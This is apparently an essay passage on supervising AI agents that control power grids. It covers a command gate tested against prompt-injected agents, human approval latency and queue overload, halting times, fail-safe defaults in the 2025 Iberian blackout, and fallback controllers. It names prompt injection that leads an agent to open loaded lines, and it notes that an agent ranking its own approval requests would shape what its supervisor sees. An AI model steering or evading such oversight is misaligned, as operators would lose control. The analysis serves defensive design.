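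This approach has a clear advantage over searching an agent's input for suspicious text, because the gate does not need to recognize an attack. If an attacker hides an instruction in a work order, a technique called prompt injection, and persuades the agent to open a heavily loaded line, the gate still checks the result of opening the line.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a 14-bus grid. A randomized program stood in for a hijacked agent and produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. All 421 were correctly formatted, so a format check released them all. A text filter released 210, and TwinGridShield released none. The gate took less than half a millisecond in almost every case.

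Rafy makes clear that the zero shows only that the software applied its rule correctly. It does not show that the rule keeps a real grid safe, because he used the same model, measurements and limits to label commands unsafe and to run the gate. The 84 percent rate of unsafe commands was a setting in the random program and does not measure how easily anyone can hijack a language model.

A further experiment made the gate's information wrong. When the demand at each bus differed from its measured value by up to 20 percent, the gate released 5.6 percent of unsafe commands. When every line's true rating was below the one in the gate's records, the share was much higher:

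| True ratings below recorded ratings by | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 30.1% |

Suppose a line's recorded rating is 100 MW, but it can carry only 80 MW. The gate would release a command that raises the flow to 90 MW, overloading the line by 12.5 percent. Errors in demand partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but if every rating is too high, the errors bias every decision in the same direction.

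The gate could allow for this by using only 80 percent of each recorded rating. It would then stop the 90 MW flow, but it would also block safe commands wherever the recorded ratings were correct. Rafy treats the size of this margin as a matter of operating policy, not of wording the agent's instructions. Operators make a similar choice when they decide how far to trust emergency ratings.

The rule may also be too strict in an emergency. If two lines are overloaded and a command would relieve only one, the gate would refuse it because the predicted state still contains an overload. Both lines would stay overloaded while the gate waited for a person. Grid-Agent's validator, by contrast, keeps changes that improve the situation. The experiment on wrong ratings did not cover this problem, because Rafy excluded the 159 of its 1,000 trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits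 before any command.

### What the tests leave out

Rare events are the hardest to test because a few successes are weak evidence that a controller can handle them. Malik's combined controller survived all 20 outage episodes, but by the formula that Mylonas and colleagues used, this result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the runs would have to resemble events on real grids. Al-Refai and colleagues note that existing tests do not fully cover cascades, corrupted measurements or outdated records of which lines are connected. They also describe a dispatch model, GAIA, whose advice in rare events could be correct but late or not urgent enough.

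A wrong record of which lines are connected could cause a gate to err as badly as a wrong rating could. Suppose the three lines rated at 400 MW each are carrying 750 MW in total, and one has already tripped but is still in the gate's model. An agent asks to open another line for repair. The gate predicts that the two remaining lines will carry 375 MW each and approves, but only one line remains, and it has to carry all 750 MW. MISO's model contained errors of this kind in 2003. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not corrupted the evidence that both an agent and its gate rely on.

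The tests also had only one controller acting at a time, so they could not reveal an interaction like the one between the S Line and San Onofre schemes in 2011. A gate that checked only line ratings might have reported a modest overload at San Onofre, but unless its model included Edison's scheme, it would not have shown that the scheme was about to cut off San Diego. Neither Malik's one-step simulation nor TwinGridShield includes the automatic schemes of neighbouring companies.

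None of the tests measured real operators at work. This omission matters even for systems that only advise, because advice can shape a decision when time is short, as Al-Refai and colleagues observe. They recommend separate permissions for advising, supervising and operating equipment, so that a system approved for one does not gradually gain the others.

### The case for deployment

Grid operators have good reason to want help because wind and solar output changes quickly, inertia is falling, and they have to combine information from several screens while a problem develops. Mylonas and colleagues counted five to eight steps to get a result from their control-room dashboard, but only one written request to get it from the assistant. An operator who can ask about an outage in a sentence may check possibilities that would otherwise seem too much trouble.

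The number of possibilities also grows faster than the grid. The 39-bus test had 1,035 pairs of outages, but a grid with 5,000 branches has about 12.5 million. If each simulation took a hundredth of a second, one processor would need almost 35 hours to run them. Software that chose the right few thousand to simulate could warn operators in time to act, and software that narrowed the search for remedies could help them respond in time. In 2003, a quick search might have found an alternative to the large cut in power transfers that AEP requested, such as a combination of switching and redispatch that operators could have carried out sooner.

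The reported response times are much too slow for short circuits but often fast enough for overloads. The Greek assistant answered in about two seconds, Grid-Agent's models took roughly 6 to 16 seconds, and GridMind's contingency analysis took 25 to 93 seconds. Agents can also do useful work without any authority over equipment. For example, an agent can repair a faulty plant model and run the required tests on it, and an engineer can review the changes before anyone uses the model.

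These benefits do not always require a language model. A simple script did better than GPT-5.5 in the search for dangerous outages, and conventional optimization has calculated dispatch for decades. Language models may still be worth using because they can understand an unusual request, combine several tools and explain the result. For finding remedies, operators would benefit most from a comparison between an agent and a good conventional optimizer on the same emergencies, with the same time limit. Grid-Agent's developers have proposed such a comparison but have not yet reported one.

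## Oversight latency: when people are too slow to intervene

Software can often propose a remedy within seconds, but in the more cautious designs a person has to approve it. Oversight latency is the time from the start of a problem until a person or supervising system has detected it, decided what to do and acted. Approval protects the grid only if this latency is shorter than the time the damage takes to spread.

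### A time budget for intervention

The condition can be written as a sum:

t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>diagnose</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>execute</sub> < *T*

Here *T* is the time from the start of the problem to the next irreversible step, such as a relay tripping a second overloaded line. Operators can reconnect that line later, but by then its power has moved onto other lines and may have tripped them too.

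Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, use a similar measure in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. An action's "Last Time To Decide" is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. In the earlier example of three lines carrying 900 MW, the loss of one line leaves 450 MW on each of the others, which they can carry for half an hour. If a spare generator in the city needs 12 minutes to start and reach the required output, operators must decide to use it within 18 minutes of the loss. If they take 5 minutes to notice the problem and 8 to diagnose it, they have 5 minutes left to choose a remedy. If an alarm failure then delayed them by 10 minutes, the generator could not be ready in time.

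Now suppose a relay will trip the next line after 40 seconds. The generator takes 12 minutes to start, so operators would have had to start it more than 11 minutes before the first line failed. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan in advance, from remedial actions, which they take in real time. If the deadline for a decision falls before the problem begins, only a preventive action can work, however alert the operators are.

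### The time available in three blackouts

The blackouts of 2003, 2011 and 2025 each had a slow phase, in which people might have acted, and a fast phase. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timings for 2025.

| Blackout | Slow phase | Fast phase | Human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour, from the line loss that left northern Ohio insecure to the Sammis-Star trip | 4 minutes 41 seconds, until the last 345 kV line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania opened | The local utility's operators did not realize their alarms had failed |
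| U.S. Southwest and Baja California, 2011 | 10 minutes 16 seconds, from the first line trip until current at San Onofre passed the separation limit | 26 seconds, until the scheme cut off San Diego | The regional coordinator issued no directives, and utilities took only limited action |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About two hours, from the first significant voltage variations | 24 seconds, from the first major generator trip to separation from France and Morocco | Operators switched reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time |

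In 2003, operators had enough time to disconnect customers or change power flows, but the problem went undetected for nearly all of that time, so carrying out those actions faster would not have helped.

The 2011 operators had much less time than they believed. A rule gave them up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security, but there was no guarantee that the grid would hold that long. Their first deadline came within 40 seconds, when the two Coachella Valley transformers tripped. The relays were set to trip them at 127 percent, not far above their emergency rating of 110 percent. A higher setting or a longer delay would have given operators more time to reduce the overload, at some risk to the transformers.

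In 2025 the fast phase was too short for people to respond. Spain lost 355 MW of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. An operator who noticed the first loss immediately would have had 19 seconds to find its cause and respond before the second.

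But people were also too slow in the minutes before, because part of Spain's voltage control depended on manually switching shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. Operators had disconnected some of them when voltage was low during earlier oscillations, and needed them again when it rose. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. According to ENTSO-E, operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching requires processing time.

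Automatic switching could have removed that delay, although it might not have prevented the blackout, which had several interacting causes. It would also have needed careful settings, because a simple voltage trigger might have repeatedly connected and disconnected the same reactor during the oscillations. Even so, the case is evidence against requiring a person to approve every action. That requirement would have been useless in the last 24 seconds, and the need for a person to act had already left the grid with less voltage control than it could have had.

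### Deciding before the emergency

Grid companies deal with short deadlines mainly by making decisions in advance. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, NERC's policy in 2003 required each utility to set up a programme of manual and automatic load shedding to stop a fall in frequency or voltage. When engineers set a relay to disconnect a district after voltage has stayed below a threshold for a few seconds, they decide months ahead whose power to cut and under what conditions. Cleveland and Akron had no such relays, so operators had to decide whether to cut power, and they did not know that a decision was needed.

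N-1 operation gives operators more time, because the loss of one line needs no immediate response and they can use the next half hour to prepare for another. In 2011, generators in San Diego and Baja California were producing 4,168 MW, 1,606 MW below the two areas' total at summer peak. With better studies of what would happen if the Arizona line failed, companies could have run more local generation beforehand. San Diego would then have imported less, and the loss of the line would have moved less power onto the remaining routes. But customers pay for the more expensive generation every hour, including the many hours when no line fails.

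An armed remedial action scheme is often cheaper than reducing the power flow, and once it has acted, operators have time to decide how to restore service. They still have to decide before the emergency whether to rely on the scheme that day or reduce the flow.

Mussi and colleagues describe the choice between preventive and remedial action as a trade-off involving cost, effectiveness and the deadline for deciding. The better choice can depend on whether operators would act in time. Suppose running extra generation for an afternoon costs $20,000 and guards against a line failure that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If the failure would cause $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $50,000, so the extra generation is worth buying. If operators could prevent the damage 90 percent of the time by acting after the failure, the expected loss would be only $5,000, and waiting would be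 cheaper. Ignoring the cost of the remedy, waiting is better only if operators succeed more than 60 percent of the time. A utility that assumes 90 percent, but whose operators would usually be too late, is taking a much larger risk than it calculated.

People who decide early don't know the exact conditions of the emergency, and the grid may change afterwards, as it did around the S Line scheme. Reviewing old settings takes staff time, but it doesn't have to be done within seconds or minutes.

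### People as supervisors of automation

Even with good settings, people still have to handle some situations, and they may be poorly prepared for them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, including taking over in difficult conditions when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control a process by hand lose some of their skill, and those who only watch it may know less about its present state when they need to step in. Simulator training helps, but it can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated.

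Her argument concerned industrial processes, and a grid company cannot use it to estimate how much skill its operators would lose or how quickly. But it does identify loss of skill as a drawback that tests of an agent's accuracy do not measure. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers now look for remedies by hand, drawing on experience and checking their ideas in simulations, with little access to automated assistants. This is slow, but it gives them regular practice in diagnosis. An agent that supplied a good remedy every day would save time but remove much of that practice.

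Mussi and colleagues want AI systems to preserve human skills, and propose assistants that learn from operators' feedback while operators learn from the assistants. They acknowledge that real examples are still limited. Their article is a perspective by researchers and industry staff, so it offers a design goal without evidence that the design works. A more familiar precaution would be to practise emergencies without the agent. NERC's policy in 2003 said grid organisations should periodically practise simulated emergencies.

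Alarms create a different problem because they arrive fastest when operators have the least time to read them. One tripped line may produce an alarm for each breaker, several for nearby overloads and others for low voltage. At five seconds each, 100 alarms take more than eight minutes to read. At that rate, an operator could have read four alarms in the 24 seconds before Spain separated from its neighbours.

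A language model could shorten this step by grouping the alarms and suggesting a common cause. That may be one of the more useful tasks for an agent, since it requires no authority over equipment. But the operator then has to decide whether to trust a one-sentence summary. Checking it against all the alarms would take as long as reading them without the summary, so the model would also need to point to the two or three readings that best support its diagnosis.

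Railway companies are exploring another way to supervise AI. In one arrangement that Mussi and colleagues describe, software detects disruptions and reschedules trains without asking for approval, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds and which trains have priority. A train can usually stop while a dispatcher decides what to do, but power keeps flowing through an overloaded line while a grid operator decides.

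### How approval queues fail

A system that needs human approval for each action can work well for months because few requests arrive at once. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to check a request and so can clear 30 an hour. If 10 arrive in a normal hour, the operator is busy a third of the time, and most requests get an answer almost immediately. A storm then damages several lines, and the agents managing different parts of the grid submit 300 requests together. The operator needs ten hours to clear them, and the average request waits about five hours.

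If each request is useful for only half an hour, the operator reaches 15 of the 300 in time, or 5 percent. Clearing them all in time would take 20 operators. The company could not justify that many based on normal hours, when one operator had been more than enough. Averages are misleading here because one disturbance causes most of the requests and also gives operators other urgent work.

Putting urgent requests first can help a great deal. If 15 of the 300 requests are urgent, an operator working in random order would reach fewer than one of them, on average, in the first half hour. An operator who knew which ones were urgent could clear all 15 in that time. But someone or something has to identify them, and an agent that ranked its own requests would be deciding what its supervisor saw first.

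The Greek assistant's confirmation requests expire after five minutes, which prevents the operator from approving one that no longer fits the state of the grid. If 300 requests arrived together and each took two minutes to check, the operator would confirm two before the others expired. The agent could resubmit them with newer data, but the queue would be just as long.

An operator under this pressure may check less. At six seconds per request, one person could approve all 300 in half an hour, but could not run a simulation or notice that a proposal covered one line when the user had asked for two. The company's records would still show that a person had approved every action.

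### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

Driverless taxis have already produced a queue of this kind. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point and that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride.

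Waymo gave its explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

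The city's account describes more serious effects. The county transportation authority summarized a hearing that city supervisors held the following March (SFCTA, 2026). More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

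Both accounts support the explanation that requests arrived faster than people could answer them, but they do not establish how many of the 1,500 cars were waiting for an answer and how many were stuck in traffic. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how many more operators it would have needed.

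The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. A firefighter with a car blocking the road had a far more urgent request than a car waiting to cross an empty intersection, but the surge delayed both. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a triage system and increased training for the hotline's dispatchers.

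Its main technical change was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively and request help less often. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet five dark signals in an hour and request help at 6 percent of them. That produces 300 requests. If outage information reduces the share to 0.6 percent, there are 30 requests, which one operator could handle at two minutes each. The cars decide more cases themselves, so the safety of the change depends on how safe those decisions are.

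A grid agent could produce a similar surge of requests for the same reason. If it has to ask an operator whenever conditions are unusual, it will ask most often during a widespread disturbance. A company would need to test the whole group of agents under those conditions, with the number of operators it plans to employ, because a test of one agent with one attentive operator would not reveal the problem.

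### Agents' response times and the time needed to stop them

The fastest Grid-Agent model took about six seconds to find remedies in simulation. On a real grid, the central computer might need another four seconds to collect new readings. That would have left 14 of the 24 seconds before Spain's separation for approval and switching, too few for a meaningful human check. Without approval, the agent might have acted in time, but so might a much simpler automatic voltage control, and engineers could work out that control's response in advance.

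An agent would have had more time to help in the 2011 blackout. GridMind's slowest contingency analysis took 93 seconds, so it would have finished more than eight minutes before the current at San Onofre passed the separation limit. Operators could have used that time to disconnect customers or start generation, if the model included the separation scheme and they trusted the result. The analysis would still have come too late for the transformers that tripped in the first 40 seconds. Agents that need approval therefore seem best suited to problems that last several minutes to about an hour, when an engineer has time to check a proposal but not to compare many options by hand.

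People may also need to stop an agent that is itself causing trouble. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for halting AI jobs on the company's research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives the same figure. The 35 seconds cover only execution, the last term in the time budget.

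Detection and diagnosis can take much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. If both steps took their full time, the total would be one hour and 35 seconds, and the halt would account for about 1 percent of it. The company has since shortened the process for at least one danger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

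These procedures are for research, and a company running a grid agent could choose shorter ones, but the figures give a sense of scale. The 35-second halt alone would have taken longer than the fast phase in Spain. An agent that sent one command every six seconds could send five more in that time, and about 600 in an hour. Stopping it from sending more would not reverse any of them. If the agent could only make small changes to generators' output, operators might have time to correct them, but if it could open transmission lines, the first few commands might start a cascade.

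## Fail-safe defaults and the 2025 Iberian blackout

A fail-safe default is the action or state that equipment falls back to when people halt the agent controlling it, or when its controller crashes, loses its data or meets a case its designers did not plan for. Stopping is a good default for a power saw, but when a device on a grid stops, the rest of the grid may have less power or less control over voltage. The default therefore has to suit the grid as well as the device. On April 28, 2025, generators in several parts of Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high for their protection settings. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, and within half a minute of the first large loss of generation, continental Spain and Portugal had no power.

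### Four possible defaults

Disconnecting is the usual default for protective equipment. This works well when the device itself is in danger and the grid can spare it, as with a line that has a short circuit, but it is dangerous when many devices disconnect together or when the grid depended on the device for something its protection does not measure. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, all the transformers between North Macedonia's 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped, which separated the two networks and blacked out the country. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the transmission grid there had been running above its 420 kV limit.

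A controller can also hold its last value. This keeps output steady through a brief loss of communication, but the value becomes less suitable as conditions change, as TenneT's frozen readings did in 2019. Earlier on the day of the Iberian blackout, operators had set Spain's direct-current link to France to carry constant power, to help damp oscillations. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that the link therefore kept exporting after generators had begun to trip and Spain was short of power. A controller frozen at its last value would have had the same effect.

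Another option is a simple local rule, such as "connect this reactor if the voltage here stays above a set level for two seconds". EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives the example of a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022. Automatic controls switched 35 reactive-power devices in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse, although voltage was briefly too low and then too high.

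Local rules can also work against the wider grid. A transformer that supplies a town normally adjusts itself to keep customers' voltage steady. If the transmission voltage falls, the transformer raises the voltage on the town's side, which lowers the transmission voltage further. According to EPRI, this happened in France's 1978 blackout, and some operators now block the adjustment in an emergency. Holding the transformer's last position is then safer than following the local rule.

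Handing control to a person is best for unfamiliar problems that develop slowly. Spain relied on operators to connect its shunt reactors, and they ran out of time to connect them all. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the official finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically and continuously could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

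### Why voltage was easy to upset

A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Production depends on the square of the line's voltage, which changes little, while absorption depends on the square of its current, so halving the current cuts absorption to a quarter. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs and raises the voltage around it. Anything that reduces the flow on long lines, including the loss of a distant generator, tends to raise voltage in this way.

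Operators had reduced those flows to stop oscillations in power and voltage on the grid, which occurred between 12:03 and 12:08 and again between 12:19 and 12:22. Investigators traced the first episode to the controls of a renewable power plant. The second was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that operators across Europe had developed such responses over years of experience. These responses were a kind of default, and they were less suited to a grid with weak voltage control than to the oscillations.

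Only ten conventional power stations in Spain were providing fast voltage response, fewer than usual, partly because of a fire at one plant. Several large conventional generators also failed to follow the rule that they supply their required reactive output at least 75 percent of the time.

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation. Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stays in proportion to their real power:

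|*Q*| = *P* × tan(arccos(*pf*))

Here *P* is real power, *Q* is reactive power and *pf* is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), whether the voltage is low or high. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 MVAr, even if the voltage is already rising.

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha calculate that this removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. In roughly the same minute, smaller wind and solar units totalling 208 MW disconnected or cut their output for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks also rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off.

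### The three main losses

ENTSO-E identified three large losses of generation within about 20 seconds.

| Time | Generation lost | Location | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada | Overvoltage protection tripped a 400/220 kV transformer |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz | Plants connected to two substations tripped on overvoltage |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | Overvoltage in some cases, unknown in most |

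The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and the grid lost that absorption immediately when they disconnected. The lines that had carried their power became more lightly loaded, so they absorbed less reactive power too. Both changes raised the voltage.

Such losses can spread from one plant to the next. Suppose three plants each absorb 100 MVAr, their relays trip at 420, 422 and 424 kV, and each loss raises the local voltage by 2 kV. If the voltage reaches 420 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 422 kV, which trips the second. The voltage then rises to 424 kV, which trips the third, and ends at 426 kV. If the second and third relays had been set to trip at 430 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 422 kV. The cascade continues as long as each loss raises the voltage enough to reach the next relay's setting.

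The three losses in Spain totaled 2,010 MW. With the smaller changes of the previous minute, the total was about 3,000 MW, roughly equal to the fast reserves of the whole continental grid. But those reserves replace real power and could not replace the lost absorption of reactive power in southern Spain.

After 12:33:18 the voltage rose sharply and generators disconnected in much larger numbers. A second later, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. No generators had tripped in Portugal until then. Its wind and solar plants above 1 MW already helped to control voltage, but its grid was too closely connected to Spain's to survive the collapse.

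### Voltage limits and protection settings

Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV network, whereas the harmonised European range is 380 to 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At Spain's upper limit, this left a margin of 0 or 5 kV before they could disconnect. A 420 kV limit would have left 15 or 20 kV.

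The narrow margin alone cannot explain the first trips. Bialek points out that transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, after all three large losses had begun. The Granada transformer tripped with 417.9 kV on its high-voltage side, within even the stricter European limit.

ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings either differed from the requirements or did not fit the needs of the grid. Some relays tripped at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

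Where a relay measures voltage also matters. Many Spanish wind and solar plants share a local network that connects to the transmission grid through a transformer. At 417.9 kV on the transmission side, a 400/220 kV transformer at its nominal ratio would produce about 230 kV on the plants' side. If its adjustable ratio were set to raise that voltage by 7 percent, it would produce 246 kV, above the 245 kV limit for Spain's 220 kV network. A relay there could trip while the grid operator's screen showed an acceptable voltage. This ratio setting is hypothetical, but Albustami and Taha note that the official report documents trips caused by high voltage on the plants' side of transformers.

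Nobody can work out exactly how much generation disconnected because of wrong settings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some owners had no fault recordings for their plants. Many clocks were also not synchronised closely enough to establish the order of events.

The organisations involved have emphasised different failures. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, recommended a review of protection settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. EPRI's review, which two large generating companies paid for, emphasised weak voltage control and more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Each emphasis suits the organisation behind it, but ENTSO-E's findings support both. Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the generating companies in April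 2026 and had announced no results when Bialek's paper appeared in August.

There had been warnings about the disconnections. EPRI describes repeated breaches of voltage limits in earlier years and frequent disconnections of generators and customers. At around 10:30 on the day of the blackout, a customer connected directly to the transmission grid was disconnected by high voltage. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip, including those in normal operation. This is an easy way to find bad defaults, because a plant that disconnects on a quiet day may do the same when the grid is under stress.

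### Why load shedding could not stop the collapse

Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal responded to low frequency, the usual sign of too little generation. Between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, frequency fell far enough to trigger it. The panel found that the load shedding operated as designed, according to Power Magazine.

High voltage caused the shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because they no longer absorbed reactive power and less power flowed on the lines. If 1,000 MW of generation trips and relays then disconnect 1,000 MW of customers, real power is back in balance. But if the generators and the customers had each been absorbing 200 MVAr, the grid now has 400 MVAr of excess reactive power. The voltage rises and trips more generators, which lowers the frequency again and leads to more load shedding.

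High voltage was already widespread and the Iberian grid was already losing step with its neighbours before load shedding began, so it would be wrong to conclude that load shedding caused the blackout. According to Bialek, the investigation also found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the collapse. Greater inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with the rest of Europe either, according to the final report, as quoted by UKERC.

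By that stage few good automatic responses remained. In a general discussion of defence schemes, EPRI explains that disconnecting either power plants or customers tends to worsen high voltage. Connecting shunt reactors helps, as does charging large batteries at full power. Deliberately blacking out the affected region might save the rest of the grid, but EPRI calls this very risky and difficult to design.

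ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators update their defence plans to detect and respond to fast voltage changes. It also recommended that load shedding account for local solar generation, so that relays do not disconnect lines that are sending power to the grid. Relays did this in Chile two months before the Iberian blackout. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

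### Ride-through: making staying connected the default

Several other recommendations would make generators stay connected where they now leave. Ride-through is the ability to stay connected through a short disturbance. A ride-through rule usually gives, for each voltage, the minimum time for which a generator must remain connected. The relay setting then has to satisfy

*t*<sub>ride</sub>(*V*) ≤ *t*<sub>trip</sub>(*V*) < *t*<sub>damage</sub>(*V*)

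where *t*<sub>ride</sub> is the time the rule requires at voltage *V*, *t*<sub>trip</sub> is the time after which the relay disconnects the generator, and *t*<sub>damage</sub> is the time after which the equipment may be harmed. Inverters are the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. If a rule requires an inverter to stay connected for 0.5 seconds at 115 percent of normal voltage, and the inverter can survive for 1 second, a relay delay of 0.7 seconds meets both conditions. If the inverter can survive for only 0.3 seconds, no setting will work, and the owner needs stronger equipment or an exemption.

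The older default of disconnecting quickly made sense. High voltage can destroy electronics, and small solar generators are especially prone to such damage, according to MIT's *3 questions shedding light why power grids go dark*. A solar system that keeps feeding a local line after the main supply is lost can also endanger repair crews who believe the line is dead. When solar supplied a tiny share of power, the grid lost almost nothing if these systems disconnected. That is no longer true in Spain, where they can affect the whole region's voltage.

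Ride-through rules lower the chance of a blackout, but they cause some wear and occasionally lead to a damaged inverter. Without a rule, owners have little reason to choose a longer delay before disconnecting, as was the case with turbine protection in 2003.

Until 2025, researchers and regulators had paid much more attention to low voltage, which usually follows a short circuit, than to high voltage. The panel asked that small solar systems be able to stay connected through periods of high voltage, and that grid operators check larger plants' settings against the requirements.

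Staying connected would not have been enough in Spain, because plants at a fixed power factor do not absorb more reactive power as voltage rises. The panel therefore recommended that generators control voltage wherever possible, and that operators automate their shunt reactors. UKERC reports that Spain's grid operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. The grid operator began authorising these plants to control voltage in October 2025, six months after the blackout.

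The panel also asked grid companies to investigate how a direct-current link could keep providing reactive power after losing its connection for real power. A device that loses one function does not always need to stop the others.

### When stopping an AI controller is safe

An AI developer may regard stopping, refusing or switching off as the safe response to a problem. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs stops a model's output even if the halting system fails. This default is sensible for research because delaying an experiment rarely harms anyone outside the company. It would also suit an assistant that only answers engineers' questions, as long as the engineers can still work without it.

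The default needs more thought once equipment depends on the software. Consider an agent that tells 40 solar plants how much reactive power to absorb. At 415 kV it has set each plant to absorb 10 MVAr, and then it stops working while the voltage climbs to 425 kV. If the plants disconnect, all of their absorption is lost. If they hold the last instruction, each continues to absorb 10 MVAr. With a local rule they could do better:

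*Q*<sub>abs</sub> = *k*(*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub>)

Setting *V*<sub>0</sub> to 410 kV and *k* to 2 MVAr per kilovolt gives the same 10 MVAr at 415 kV, but 30 MVAr at 425 kV. A person might find a better allocation among the 40 plants, but only if the voltage took several minutes to rise. The local rule would also need testing on all the plants together, because controls that are stable at one plant can oscillate when many respond to one another. A plant's controls caused such an oscillation in Spain half an hour before the blackout.

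Refusing a request usually has the same effect as holding the last value. If an agent refuses to open a line, the line stays closed, which is harmless on an ordinary day but may leave another line overloaded in an emergency. The TwinGridShield gate described earlier has this weakness because it would refuse a command that relieved only one of two overloads.

A refusal can do more harm in the middle of a task than at the start. To move customers from one transformer to another without interrupting their supply, an operator may briefly connect both transformers and then disconnect the old one. While both are connected, a short circuit could draw more current than the breakers can safely interrupt. An agent that completed the first step and refused the second would leave both transformers connected, a condition meant to last only seconds. Engineers could avoid this by having the agent check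 the whole sequence before it starts and by marking the points where it can safely stop.

Dependence on a controller can also grow after a company installs it. The three lines in the earlier example can securely carry 800 MW without special automation. If a good controller leads operators to allow 900 MW, switching it off during a busy hour leaves the grid 100 MW above its secure limit. The company could treat the controller like a line or generator under the N-1 rule and allow only flows that the grid could survive if the controller stopped. This would lose part of the controller's benefit, unless another device could take over quickly enough.

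The Iberian blackout shows that a default can protect each device and still endanger the grid, and that owners may not discover this by testing one device at a time. The blackout involved ordinary relays and fixed control rules, so it is not evidence of how often learned controllers fail.

### Falling back to a simpler controller

Engineers in other fields have a design, called Simplex, for using a complex controller without trusting it completely. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. On a grid, the advanced controller might be a neural network that chooses reactive-power settings to reduce losses. The simple one might connect reactors in a fixed order when voltage rises.

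The monitor does not have to judge whether the neural network's reasoning is correct. It needs to know the recovery region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the grid within safe limits. If *R* is this region and Δ is the time until the simple controller could take over, the monitor may leave the neural network in charge only if

every state the grid could reach within Δ lies in *R*

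A monitor that waits for a limit to be broken will often switch too late. If voltage is rising at a steady *r* kilovolts per second, the highest safe switching point is

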